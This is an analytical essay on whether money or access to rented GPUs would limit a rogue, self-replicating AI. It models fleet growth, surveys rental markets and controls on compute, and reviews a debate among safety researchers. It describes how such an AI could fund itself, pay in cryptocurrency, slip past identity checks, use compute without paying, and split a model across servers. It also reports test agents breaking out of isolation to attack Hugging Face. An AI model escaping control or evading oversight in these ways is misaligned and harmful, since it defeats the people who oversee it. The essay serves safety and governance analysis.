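# Is access to compute, rather than money, the binding constraint on a rogue AI?

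## What the question means and how AI computing power is rented

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends outside the control of any person or organisation. It would need compute, the processing capacity used to train or run AI models. Most compute today comes from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that data-centre owners rent out by the hour, month or year. Writers on AI risk disagree about what would stop a rogue AI from renting as many GPUs as it wanted. Some think only a lack of money would, since anyone who can pay can rent. Others think sellers, queues and contracts would keep out even a buyer with plenty of money. A third group thinks neither limit is the important one.

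### Running copies and training successors

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists what an AI system would have to do to spread without human help: earn money, acquire computing resources, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when circumstances or security measures change. These are separate tasks, so a system could earn money and still fail to acquire computing resources.

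A copy of an AI needs its own machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the dangers of advanced models, defines a replica as the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), its application code and its runtime environment, all working on another machine. The copy occupies that machine for as long as it runs, so the cost recurs every month.

How much hardware a rogue AI needs depends on the model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, rates it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster, because frontier models are relatively small. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cautions that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware. Both may be right, since a cluster can be small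 by a regulator's standards and still be more than a new customer can rent when supply is short.

Training a successor requires a different kind of rental from running copies. All the GPUs work on one job, and *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes how they routinely exchange gradients (the corrections that each training step makes to the model) all at once over a dedicated fast network. The buyer therefore needs a cluster, meaning many nodes joined by such a network. A node is one server, usually with eight GPUs. Copies can run on unconnected nodes from different sellers. If eight sellers each have one spare node, a buyer can run copies on all 64 GPUs but can train in the ordinary way on only eight. The supply for running copies is the total across all sellers, while the supply for training is the largest cluster that any one seller will rent out. Very large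 models fall somewhere in between, because one copy may need several nodes joined by a fast link.

### Money and access in one formula

A limit is a binding constraint if loosening it slightly would let the buyer obtain more, while loosening any other limit would change nothing. Suppose a buyer has M dollars a month, one GPU costs p dollars a month, and sellers will supply at most Q GPUs to this particular buyer. The number of GPUs the buyer ends up with is

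C = min(M/p, Q)

The first term is the amount of compute the AI could pay for, and the second is the amount sellers will provide to it. The smaller of the two is the binding constraint.

Sellers quote prices per GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour, so p needs a conversion. An average month has 365/12 × 24 = 730 hours. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) also uses 730 GPU-hours as the size of a planned contract that would let traders bet on, or insure against, changes in rental prices. CME, a Chicago exchange operator, has since postponed the launch and still lacks regulatory approval, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*.

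GPU rental prices are usually compared using the H100, Nvidia's 2022 data-centre GPU. *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the market and also brokers some deals in it, put the price of a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 per GPU-hour in March 2026. That makes p about $1,716 a month, so a buyer with $1 million a month could pay for about 583 GPUs. If sellers offer only 64, which is eight nodes, then C is 64, the bill is about $110,000 a month, and the remaining $890,000 goes unspent. Access is the binding constraint in this case, because another $1 million would add no GPUs, while a ninth node would add eight.

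The binding constraint changes from money to access at a monthly budget of M* = pQ, here about $110,000. Below that budget, money is the constraint. A buyer with $50,000 a month can rent only 29 GPUs, so access to a ninth node would not help because the buyer could not afford it.

A shortage raises the price p and lowers Q, so M*, the budget at which access becomes the limit, can rise or fall. At the October 2025 price of $1.70 per GPU-hour, 64 GPUs cost about $79,000 a month, so if Q had been the same as in 2026, M* would have been lower. But Q also changes with the market. According to SemiAnalysis, cloud companies competed on price before late 2025 to keep their machines busy, and have since been able to choose among clients.

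The formula treats Q as a fixed number, and whether it really is fixed matters more than anything else in the model. If sellers will supply 64 GPUs at $2.35 and 200 at $4.70, the buyer with $1 million offers the higher price. That buyer could pay for 291 GPUs but gets 200, for about $686,000. Access is a soft limit in this case, because offering more money raises Q. If sellers will supply only 64 GPUs at any price, paying $4.70 doubles the bill to about $220,000 and brings no extra GPUs, so access is a hard limit. Hard limits come from what economists call rationing, in which sellers share out scarce goods by queue, quota or choice of customer instead of raising the price until demand falls.

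"Offering more" can also mean something other than a higher hourly rate. In early 2026 sellers were negotiating for longer contracts and larger prepayments as well as better prices, and could pick start and end dates to suit their own inventory. Renting 64 H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour per GPU costs about $1.32 million. With the typical prepayment of 25%, the buyer owes about $329,000, or three months' rent, on the first day. In Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, the management of IREN, a company that rents out GPUs, describes a five-year deal in which the customer prepaid about 90% of the cost of the GPUs. A buyer with a good monthly income but no savings could therefore be unable to get a contract that a buyer with savings could. The constraint is still money, but comparing monthly income with monthly rent would miss it.

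### Who sells GPU time

Patel and Nishball sorted the sellers into four groups in October 2024. Hyperscalers are the very large general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which charge well above the rest, helped by their existing business customers. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Four of them (CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda) were far ahead of a couple of dozen emerging neoclouds, most of which had fewer than 10,000 GPUs or none yet installed. Most of the clusters that neoclouds were then building had 2,048 GPUs or fewer. The fourth group, brokers, platforms and marketplaces, own no GPUs and match owners with renters.

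Patel and Nishball also describe an arrangement outside these groups that put a hard limit on access. Some venture capital firms set up clusters only for companies in their portfolios or otherwise tied to them, and rented out 512 or 1,000 GPUs for short periods, well below the market price, in exchange for equity. No one else could rent these GPUs at any price.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has since joined the sellers. It develops the Grok models, and it now rents computing capacity to two competing AI developers, Anthropic and Google, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates by Up to 35%*.

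### Three segments, three kinds of buyer

SemiAnalysis divides the market by rental length. Its short-term category covers rentals under three months: on-demand capacity (GPUs rented by the hour with no commitment), spot capacity (usually cheaper, but the provider can take it back) and short contracts. Much of this is sellers' leftover capacity, though a few firms, including Runpod and Lambda, focus on short-term rentals. The buyers want GPUs without a long commitment, and they include startups that go through brokers such as Ornn.

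Mid-length contracts run from three months to about three years. Smaller AI laboratories and companies built around AI products mostly sign contracts for one to three years. SemiAnalysis treats the one-year contract as the most sensitive gauge of scarcity because it reflects both ordinary business demand and overflow from the largest buyers.

The big AI laboratories sign the longest leases, four to five years, for clusters that draw 50 or 100 megawatts or more, roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 GPUs. Neoclouds like these deals because a handful of them fills a data centre and because banks will lend against them. Since the loan depends partly on who the buyer is, an unknown buyer offering the same rent would be worth less to the neocloud. A hyperscaler often signs as the tenant and passes the compute on to a laboratory, because its credit rating gets the neocloud a cheaper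 loan.

Most rentals, by value, are medium- or long-term. A newcomer that cannot sign for a year is limited to short-term rentals, for which providers usually post a fixed on-demand rate. They cut the rate if too many machines are idle and may raise it if all are busy, but only occasionally and in steps. For example, if a provider has 1,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour and demand rises from 700 to 950, the price stays at $2.50. If demand reaches 1,200, the price is still $2.50, but requests for 200 GPUs go unserved. In the formula, p is unchanged, but Q is zero for the next customer.

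The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows this happening. On-demand H100s cost between $2.20 and $3.00 in every month from October 2025 to January 2026. From February, they are listed as "Sold Out" with no price. One-year contract prices began to edge up in January, and the midpoint of their range went from $1.70 in October to $2.35 in March. Price rises did not quickly free up on-demand machines, because existing customers kept them.

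### What the price indices measure

Buyers and sellers of compute mostly negotiate in private. According to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*, two companies can pay very different rates for identical capacity without knowing it. Several firms now publish price indices to address this, but the indices do not all measure the same thing.

Some price measures start from advertised rates. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method, averages posted on-demand prices every hour, leaving out the hyperscalers and capping any one provider's weight at 25%. It drops a provider whose average price jumps by more than a third until that price is back near the others, and if fewer than five providers remain, it repeats the previous value. These rules are sensible guards against bad data, but they would also slow the index's response to a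 sudden squeeze, when a few sellers raise their prices first and others have nothing left to list. S&P Global Energy began publishing daily assessments of on-demand and interruptible prices in December 2026, for the H100 and its successors, the H200, B200 and B300.

Other sources track contract prices. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month about the cost of one-year H100 contracts, publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and checks it against actual deals. Compute Desk (2026) uses verified private transactions for bulk reserved capacity. Ornn builds its index only from completed transactions, according to *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026).

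Reported rental prices depend a good deal on how they are measured. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put an index of completed neocloud rentals at $2.74 per GPU-hour and the median advertised rate at $3.53. The two figures use different data and cover different days, so the gap is not simply a discount. SemiAnalysis's own measures diverged more sharply. Its composite index, an hourly mean that mixes prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces with survey results, stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026, while its one-year contract price rose by almost 40% and on-demand capacity ran out.

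Even a carefully built price index is evidence only about p. Evidence about Q has to come from other sources, such as sold-out notices, waiting times for new clusters, and the share of sellers who say they have nothing available when asked.

Both kinds of evidence suggest three phases in the market since 2023. GPUs were scarce in 2023–2024, and SemiAnalysis' composite stood at $6.62 in the second half of 2023. A glut followed from late 2024 through most of 2025, and one-year H100 contracts fell to $1.70 by October 2025. Shortage returned in early 2026, with on-demand H100s sold out from February. But by November, contract prices for the newer B300 had fallen 10% in a month, according to a SemiAnalysis figure reported in Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*.

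## The case that money is the constraint

People who think money is the constraint believe that, in the formula C = min(M/p, Q), the number of GPUs sellers will supply (Q) is always larger than the number the buyer can afford (M/p). A rogue AI's compute would then depend only on its income and the price of a GPU-hour. An AI also does its work on compute, so it can use the GPUs it rents to earn money for more.

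Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, co-author of *The AI Risk Spectrum*, made this argument in May 2024, in a warning about AIs that copy themselves from one computer to another and adapt to attempts to stop them. One of the main variables, he wrote, was "whether the AI can pay for cloud GPUs". Suppose a GPU costs $1 an hour. If an AI could earn $1 an hour, continuously and without help, he expected something like exponential growth. (Strictly, $1 an hour only pays the rent, and growth has to come from earnings above that.)

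Segerie thought the number of copies would probably level off at some point. This did not reassure him, because even a stable population could be very hard to eradicate when any surviving copy can spread again. His claim is therefore easier to defend, since it requires only that a paying stranger can find a few GPUs somewhere, not that any one seller has thousands to offer.

Holden Karnofsky had made a larger claim two years earlier in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that the first AI with human-level skills would take 10^30 computing operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computers that trained it could therefore run it for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each. He supposed that the copies could earn money and "buy or rent more hardware", and that their number could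 reach the billions. He wrote little about the sellers, though a footnote points out that customers generally don't have to show up in person to rent server time from a company such as Amazon. That is true of opening an account, but it doesn't show that the company has any GPUs free.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states the idea more formally. An agent becomes self-funding when its expected revenue covers its operating costs: running the model, tools, cloud rental, transaction fees and failed attempts. Once its savings exceed a "replication budget", it can pay for another copy. In response to the objection that cloud companies and governments control the infrastructure and could prevent this, the paper argues that such control would make self-funding agents rarer but would not eliminate them. This concedes a good deal, since anything that keeps agents rare also limits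 how much compute they can get.

### Turning money into compute

An AI with money would still have to find sellers who accept it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) gives a reason to expect that this would be easy. Cryptocurrency payments need no bank, so no bank can freeze the account or halt the transfer. Marino and Juels call acquiring cryptocurrency "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources, because cryptocurrency is so easy to swap for goods and services.

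They also note that a smart contract, a blockchain program that pays out automatically once its conditions are met, guarantees payment to a seller who delivers. A well-meaning supplier of compute might never learn that the customer was an AI. They acknowledge that the authorities regain some control wherever people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and that the issuers of some dollar-linked coins can freeze funds.

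A payment guarantee removes the risk that a stranger won't pay, which is one reason to turn the stranger away. It cannot free a GPU that another customer is using. It is also expensive for the buyer, because a smart contract can pay out only the money it holds. To guarantee a year's rent this way, an AI would have to deposit a year's rent.

*AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024), written by a sceptic of AI catastrophe, argues that autonomous replication is extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, because models lack the skills and developers know how to confine them. But Rohlf expects that a capable agent would earn more than enough from ordinary online work to keep running and copy itself, since small payments add up for a system that works around the clock. A single bug bounty (a reward for reporting a security flaw) could be worth tens of thousands of dollars and pay for several months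 of compute. That estimate is roughly right for a small operation. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, a node of eight GPUs costs about $13,700 a month, so a $40,000 bounty would cover nearly three months.

Rohlf doubts that such work could pay for training new models, which would take income on the scale of ransomware. He puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, enough to rent 1,000 GPUs for almost three months at $2.35 per GPU-hour. So Rohlf also treats earnings as the limit, with far more needed to train a successor than to run copies.

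The evidence on what agents can earn is thin. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is $1.19 an hour, enough to rent a GPU at Segerie's price of $1 an hour but not at $1.70. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test in which leading agents completed about 2.5% of the work on real freelance projects. Both results date from 2025, and agents have improved since. Still, in April 2026 Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long.

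### A model of growth

Segerie's reasoning can be written as a small model. Each copy of the AI earns r dollars an hour and runs on g GPUs at a price of p dollars per GPU-hour, so its rent is

c = g × p

If r is less than c, the copy loses money every hour until it has to stop. If r is more than c, it saves r − c an hour. A new copy costs K to start, and K is one month's rent in advance, or 730 × c. If the copies pool their savings and spend everything on new copies, their number grows exponentially and doubles every

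T = ln 2 × K/(r − c)

Suppose a copy needs one node of eight GPUs and earns $20 an hour. The $20 is invented, since nobody knows what a rogue AI would earn, but it is close to what a node has recently cost. At $1.70 per GPU-hour the rent is $13.60 an hour, the surplus is $6.40 and K is $9,928. The first copy needs 1,551 hours, or about 65 days, to save for the second. Two copies save twice as fast and can afford a third in 32 days, and three copies can afford a fourth in another 22. Going from two copies to four therefore takes 54 days, and going from four to eight takes 49. The doubling time keeps falling towards ln 2 × 65, or about 45 days.

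The table repeats the calculation for the March 2026 price of a one-year contract, $2.35, and the October 2026 average for completed rentals, $2.74. The last column shows the result if sellers ask for three months' rent in advance, as they typically do for a one-year contract.

| Price per GPU-hour | Rent per copy, per hour | Surplus per hour | Doubling time, one month in advance | Doubling time, three months in advance |
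|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | $13.60 | $6.40 | 45 days | 134 days |
| $2.35 | $18.80 | $1.20 | 330 days | 991 days |
| $2.74 | $21.92 | −$1.92 | no growth | no growth |

A 38% price rise, from $1.70 to $2.35, makes the doubling time more than seven times as long. Most of the increase is because the surplus falls by about four-fifths, and the rest is because K rises with the rent. The surplus disappears at $2.50, and at $2.74 each copy loses about $1,400 a month.

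Costs that the model leaves out also matter a great deal close to break-even. Qu and colleagues count tools, fees and failed attempts as well as rent. If these extra costs came to $1 an hour, the surplus at $2.35 would fall from $1.20 to 20 cents, and the doubling time would be more than five years.

The doubling time grows in proportion to the prepayment, because each new copy ties up that amount, K. This assumes the seller credits the prepayment against the last months of the lease, so the copy has to find the same sum again when it renews. An AI that had to deposit a full year's rent would double every 538 days even at $1.70. A seller can therefore slow the AI's growth by asking for more money up front, while still renting to it.

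### How much depends on earnings

The formula is simpler if the prepayment is m months' rent. The doubling time in months is then

T = 0.69 × m/(r/c − 1)

The doubling time depends only on m and the ratio of earnings to rent. The $20 copy looks fragile because its earnings are so close to its rent. A copy that earned $100 an hour, also an invented figure but a plausible wage for skilled professional work, would double in about five days at $2.35, about six days at $2.74, and about 24 days at the $6.62 of the 2023 shortage.

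The best argument that money is the constraint is that an AI with high earnings could still get compute during a shortage. The price rises of 2026 would ruin an AI that earned slightly more than its rent, but one that earned several times its rent could absorb them. If sellers allocate scarce GPUs to the highest bidder, a high-earning AI can outbid most other customers, and a shortage only raises its costs. Sellers could still stop it by refusing to sell to it at any price, which is what the other side of the debate predicts.

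The number of GPUs each copy needs matters as much as its earnings. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves onto a machine they already had access to, including some with only 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU copy earning $20 an hour cannot cover its rent, but a one-GPU copy with the same earnings would double every three or four days. A smaller model would presumably earn less, though, and so double more slowly.

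High prices also make enforcement easier. Qu and colleagues argue that a population of agents persists if it starts new copies faster than others shut them down. If rent is due a month in advance, 100 copies that each earn $20 an hour can pay for 47 new ones a month at $1.70, but only about six at $2.35. If providers or the police shut down 10% of copies each month, the population grows quickly at the lower price and shrinks at the higher one.

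### A simulated fleet

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built something close to this model in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, using ordinary rented servers instead of GPUs. Each server shares freely licensed videos, holds its own Bitcoin and decides every twelve hours whether to renew its lease or pay for a new server. They ran the real software against a simulated Bitcoin network and server marketplace.

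With a lump sum of €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last lease ran out on day 153. With income, it grew from one server to about 70 in 60 days, doubling roughly every ten days. Each server had to keep a reserve after paying for a new one, normally enough for 90 days' rent, and an inherited setting made some more cautious than others. While income lasted, the less cautious half reproduced about 50% faster. This is the effect of K in the model, since money in reserve cannot start a new copy. The extra caution didn't help when income stopped either, as the more cautious servers expired slightly faster.

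The experiment confirms that the mechanism works, but it provides no evidence about whether the conditions for it hold. Dogariu and Pouwelse set income at ten times rent, partly because their simulated network lost about half of all payments. Their workstation could run only around 60 servers at once, so they cut off the fleet's income whenever it reached 60. The simulation therefore represented a hardware limit as a shortage of money, and the marketplace never ran out of servers to rent.

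### What the model assumes about sellers

The model includes a price for compute but no sellers. The conclusion that money buys compute therefore assumes that supply at the posted price is unlimited, that sellers will serve anyone who pays, and that the buyer is too small to move the price. Evidence from the GPU market can test all three assumptions, though not equally well.

The assumption of unlimited supply is the easiest to check, because market researchers track supply. It failed for on-demand H100s in early 2026. Once they had sold out, a copy of the AI that had saved a month's rent could not have rented one. The glut of 2024 and 2025 is the best place to look for a period when the assumption held.

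Whether sellers would serve any customer who pays is harder to test, because there is no known record of a rogue AI as a customer. There is some evidence on the AI's side of the transaction. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested seven leading models on the skills they would need to replicate. The models were good at navigating compute providers' websites, renting machines of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed completely at a test based on financial companies' identity checks. The tests are more than a year old and newer models might do better, but the results show that a model can know how to pay and still fail to become a customer. The closest evidence about sellers is how they chose among ordinary customers when GPUs were short, and what happened to Chinese firms that had money but were subject to American export rules.

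One copy on eight GPUs is too small a buyer to move the price of compute, but exponential growth soon changes that. After ten doublings there are 1,024 copies on 8,192 GPUs, four times the size of most clusters that neoclouds were building in 2024. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from the better-known *AI 2027*, has about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. Most of them exist to earn money and spend most of it on more compute. At eight GPUs each, a million copies would need eight million GPUs. That much demand would drive up the price, and the eight-GPU copies earning $20 an hour would stop growing once it reached $2.50 per GPU-hour. Their earnings might also fall as more copies competed for the same work. The scenario allows for something like this with a "saturation" point, beyond which bottlenecks make further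 growth difficult.

A price rise tightens the money limit even if sellers turn nobody away. The AI that doubles every 45 days when GPUs rent for $1.70 an hour can't pay its rent at $2.74. So if a rogue AI stopped growing during a shortage, that alone would not show that access was the constraint. Its bank balance would be better evidence, because an AI limited by access would have savings it couldn't spend, while one limited by money would have nothing left over. Suppose GPUs cost $1.70 an hour but sellers would supply this AI with only 64. Starting from one copy, it would reach eight after about 168 days, and then save about $37,000 a month that it couldn't spend on more GPUs.

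## The case that access is the constraint, and the case that neither is

Writers on the other side of the debate accept that a capable AI could make money, but they doubt that it could turn much of that money into GPUs. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made this case in 2024 in a reply to Segerie's warning.

Ngo thought that AIs spreading without permission would have to live "at the fringes of human society", constantly fighting off people trying to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories, with far less compute. If they grew enough to spend large amounts of money, they would have to fool the police and everyone else who might notice. His doubts were about AIs at or slightly above human level, since he thought superintelligent AIs could manage all of this.

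Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that rogue AIs would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, an advantage no human group has had. Ngo answered that more labour would make them easier to detect. If the AIs planned to make money from crime and then buy compute legitimately, he thought the crime would be hard to stop but the payments for compute would be "relatively easy to stop".

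He didn't spell out why, but the asymmetry is plausible. A criminal can take money from millions of possible victims in any country, and the police cannot protect all of them. GPUs have to be rented from the people who own them, and there are far fewer owners than possible victims. Cryptocurrency hides the payment from banks, but the owner can still refuse to rent.

The clusters that the biggest laboratories lease start at about 24,000 GPUs. Renting that many H100s at $2.35 an hour would cost about $41 million a month, about eight times Rohlf's figure for the average ransomware payment, and the laboratories' GPUs are newer and faster than H100s. An AI with $1 million a month could rent 583 H100s at that price. Ngo thought that an AI spending millions of dollars on compute would in effect be a large criminal organisation, with many ways for the authorities to catch it.

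A simple calculation illustrates his claim that spending attracts scrutiny. Suppose each rented server has a 2% chance each month of drawing an investigation, and one investigation exposes the whole operation (both assumptions are invented). An AI with eight servers then has an 85% chance of getting through a month undetected, one with 64 servers has a 27% chance, and one with 800 has about one chance in ten million. In this case the limit Q in the formula C = min(M/p, Q) is the most the AI can rent in total before somebody notices, and more money doesn't raise it.

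The result depends on the second assumption. If discovering one server revealed nothing about the others, the AI would lose about 2% of its servers a month however many it had, and could replace them with its earnings.

Segerie replied that people might not react before a serious incident, and that identity checks by cloud companies might not catch every copy. Another participant put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at around 60%, and knew of no law in any country against an AI merely existing on its own. A third shared Segerie's worry but thought that identity checks at every provider were feasible and would slow an AI's first steps a lot. That is a concession to the access view, since an AI is most vulnerable while it has only a few copies.

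### What makes chips easier to control than money

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument that governments could control access to compute. The paper, which Ngo co-authored, appeared three months before this exchange and gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or people.

Large amounts of compute are detectable. An eight-GPU H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a supercomputer with 20,000 H100s uses more than 25 megawatts before cooling, in a building that needs permits and a large power connection. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep other people off it, by unplugging it if necessary. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, but nobody else can use a chip while one customer is using it. Officials can quantify compute by counting chips and looking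 up how fast they are. A handful of firms control the supply. In 2024, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

These reasons are much stronger for a supercomputer than for one rented server. A single server uses about as much power as ten American homes, which nobody would spot from outside. Supply is most concentrated among the chipmakers and becomes less so as the chips pass to hyperscalers, then to dozens of neoclouds, then to marketplaces.

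Sastry and colleagues accept much of this. They estimate that a single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips, which makes it "extremely difficult" to find the computers running it. They also recommend that governments exempt small-scale computing from regulation, to protect privacy and avoid burdening the economy. A government that followed this advice would not regulate an eight-GPU rental.

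Excludability needs the most care, because a seller who can refuse a customer may not want to. Sastry and colleagues would rather have regulators decide who qualifies for access, because cloud companies profit from granting too much of it. The temptation to accept a doubtful customer is greatest when GPUs are idle. An empty eight-GPU server that could rent for $1.70 per GPU-hour costs its owner about $326 a day in lost income. During a shortage, the owner can refuse the same customer and lose nothing.

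Governments also have to know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips as one way to find out, but only as an idea to explore.

The case for controlling chips also weakens over time, though unevenly. Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability each year, and progress in splitting a training run across several data centres would make large runs harder to spot. But the most capable models still take more compute than their predecessors. Controlling chips is therefore better at keeping a rogue AI behind the leaders than at keeping it from running at all, which is close to what Ngo argued.

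### Too many sellers to shut out

Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave the most detailed answer to Ngo. He assumed that a rogue AI would have money, but thought it would still have to buy or rent GPUs, maintain any that it didn't rent from a cloud company, and avoid the police.

He thought the GPUs would be the easy part. Nobody tracks many of the world's GPUs, including data-centre chips like the H100, and he could buy or rent them from "tons of different places" with hardly any check on his identity. He thought the effort needed to stop AIs from getting any GPUs at all, in a world like that of 2024, "seems crazy". If the United States and its allies cracked down, other countries might adopt looser rules, perhaps to attract AI talent frustrated by the new controls.

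Greenblatt agreed that it would be hard to lock down legitimate compute, because the authorities would have to control the sale and rental of ordinary eight-GPU servers. Another participant mentioned having rented three of them the week before without any identity check. Those servers have 24 GPUs in total, enough for three copies in the previous section's growth model. But the customer was human, and the example shows only that some sellers made few checks in 2024, when they had servers to offer. It doesn't show what they would do if demand exceeded supply.

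Wijk argued only that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be hard to shut down completely, even if the world tried. He noted that states have seldom eliminated hacker networks or insurgent groups, even after spending heavily on it. He did not claim that rogue AIs could get 5% of all GPUs, or as many as a well-funded company. He thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and that their position would get worse as governments and manufacturers handled each new generation of chips with more care.

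Even well below 5% of the world's AI chips could run a lot of AIs. According to a comment on *AI 2027*, the leading company in that scenario could run roughly a million copies of its model on about 15% of the chips. At that rate, 5% would run about 330,000 copies and 0.1% more than 6,000. These are rough figures for a fictional model, but they explain how Wijk can concede that rogue AIs would get only a small share of the supply and still think the problem serious.

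Greenblatt worried most about a future in which governments slow AI development and rogue AIs don't comply. The laboratories' lead in compute would then stop growing. Ngo thought that a world able to coordinate a slowdown could also suppress rogue AIs. Greenblatt gave this perhaps a 60% chance of being true, which he didn't find reassuring. Neither of them discussed what a slowdown would do to the supply of GPUs for rent. If the biggest laboratories trained less, their GPUs would go back on the market, so rents would fall and more machines would be available to small buyers unless regulators stepped in.

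### Compute without a purchase

The money view and the access view both assume that the AI must buy or rent its compute. A third group of arguments drops this assumption. An AI might run on machines it has not paid for, or something else might stop it before money or sellers mattered.

Unpaid compute adds a term to the formula:

C = min(M/p, Q) + S

S is the number of GPUs the AI uses without paying. It does not depend on the AI's income or on what sellers think of the AI. Because these GPUs have no rent, the break-even problem from the previous section disappears, and even an AI that earned almost nothing could keep running.

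What limits S is how soon the owners notice. If the AI gains a GPUs a day and an owner takes d days on average to notice and remove it, then in the long run

S = a × d

In an example with invented numbers, an AI that gained 10 GPUs a day and kept each for two weeks would have 140 at any one time. If owners noticed and removed it within three days, it would have at most 30. Sastry and colleagues are confident that owners can detect intruders by monitoring how much power and processing their machines use, and can then easily expel them.

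The price of compute affects d as well. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, a missing eight-GPU server costs its owner about $450 a day in lost rent, and customers will complain if it is slow. In a glut, the same server might sit idle for weeks without anyone checking it. The supply of unpaid compute should therefore shrink in a shortage, just when rented compute becomes expensive and hard to get, so an AI couldn't count on one to replace the other.

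Nobody has good figures on how much compute a rogue AI could hold this way. One writer in this debate forecast in 2026 that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the compute used to run AI models, because data-centre GPUs are too valuable for their owners to neglect. Others objected that many companies secure their ordinary computers badly. Both may be right, because most badly guarded machines don't have data-centre GPUs.

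The largest pool of compute an AI could use without paying is probably the one it already runs on. Greenblatt raised this concern in 2024, writing about AIs that cause serious harm through the access their own developers give them. An incident in July 2026 shows how it could happen. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. In METR's account, though, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to get compute.

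### Missing skills and the wrong hardware

An AI that could get compute might still lack the skills to use it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, reports, based on UK AISI's tests from 2025, that models can copy themselves on their own machine but that copying themselves to outside infrastructure "remains out of reach". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* came out a month earlier with the opposite conclusion in its title. It argues that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to cheap, widely available hardware, and that once copies have spread there is "no single off switch". Because the survey relies on older evidence, it probably overstates how much a lack of skill still limits AIs.

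Measurements of how long AIs can work alone support the same conclusion. In August 2025 Grey and Segerie reported that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks about 2 hours and 17 minutes long, whereas they thought replication would require weeks of independent work. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the task length doubles roughly every four months. On that trend it would pass 80 hours, or two working weeks, in the spring of 2027. By May 2026 METR had already put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

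Succeeding half of the time is a low standard for an AI that has to keep itself running. If it faced one such task a week and a single failure ended the operation, it would last four weeks about 6% of the time. Most failures wouldn't be fatal, but a missed payment or a lost password might be. An AI could therefore have money and willing sellers of compute and still stop running because of its own mistakes.

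The available hardware can also be the wrong kind, with too little memory to run the model. In the 2024 exchange, Greenblatt guessed that the weights of a future leading model might take up 5 terabytes after compression. An eight-GPU H100 server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the model would need at least eight servers, and he suggested eight to twelve. The 64 GPUs in the first section's example would barely hold one copy of the weights, with almost no memory left for running the model. Holding the weights on gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each would take more than 200 cards.

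Splitting a model across servers is possible because each server can hold some of the layers and pass its intermediate results to the next. Wijk worked out whether an ordinary data-centre connection of 1 gigabyte per second would be fast enough. He assumed a model with 10 trillion parameters spread over 20 servers:

- Each token (a word or part of a word) requires about 32 kilobytes to pass between servers, so the connection could carry about 30,000 tokens a second. He halved this to 15,000 to be realistic.
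- Only a quarter of the model works on any one token, so each server does about 250 billion operations per token.
- At 15,000 tokens a second that makes 3.75 quadrillion operations a second for each server, or 20–25% of what the server can do.

Wijk called this borderline and thought it would probably work. The AI would waste about three-quarters of the processing power it rented, but it wouldn't need the fast network that training requires.

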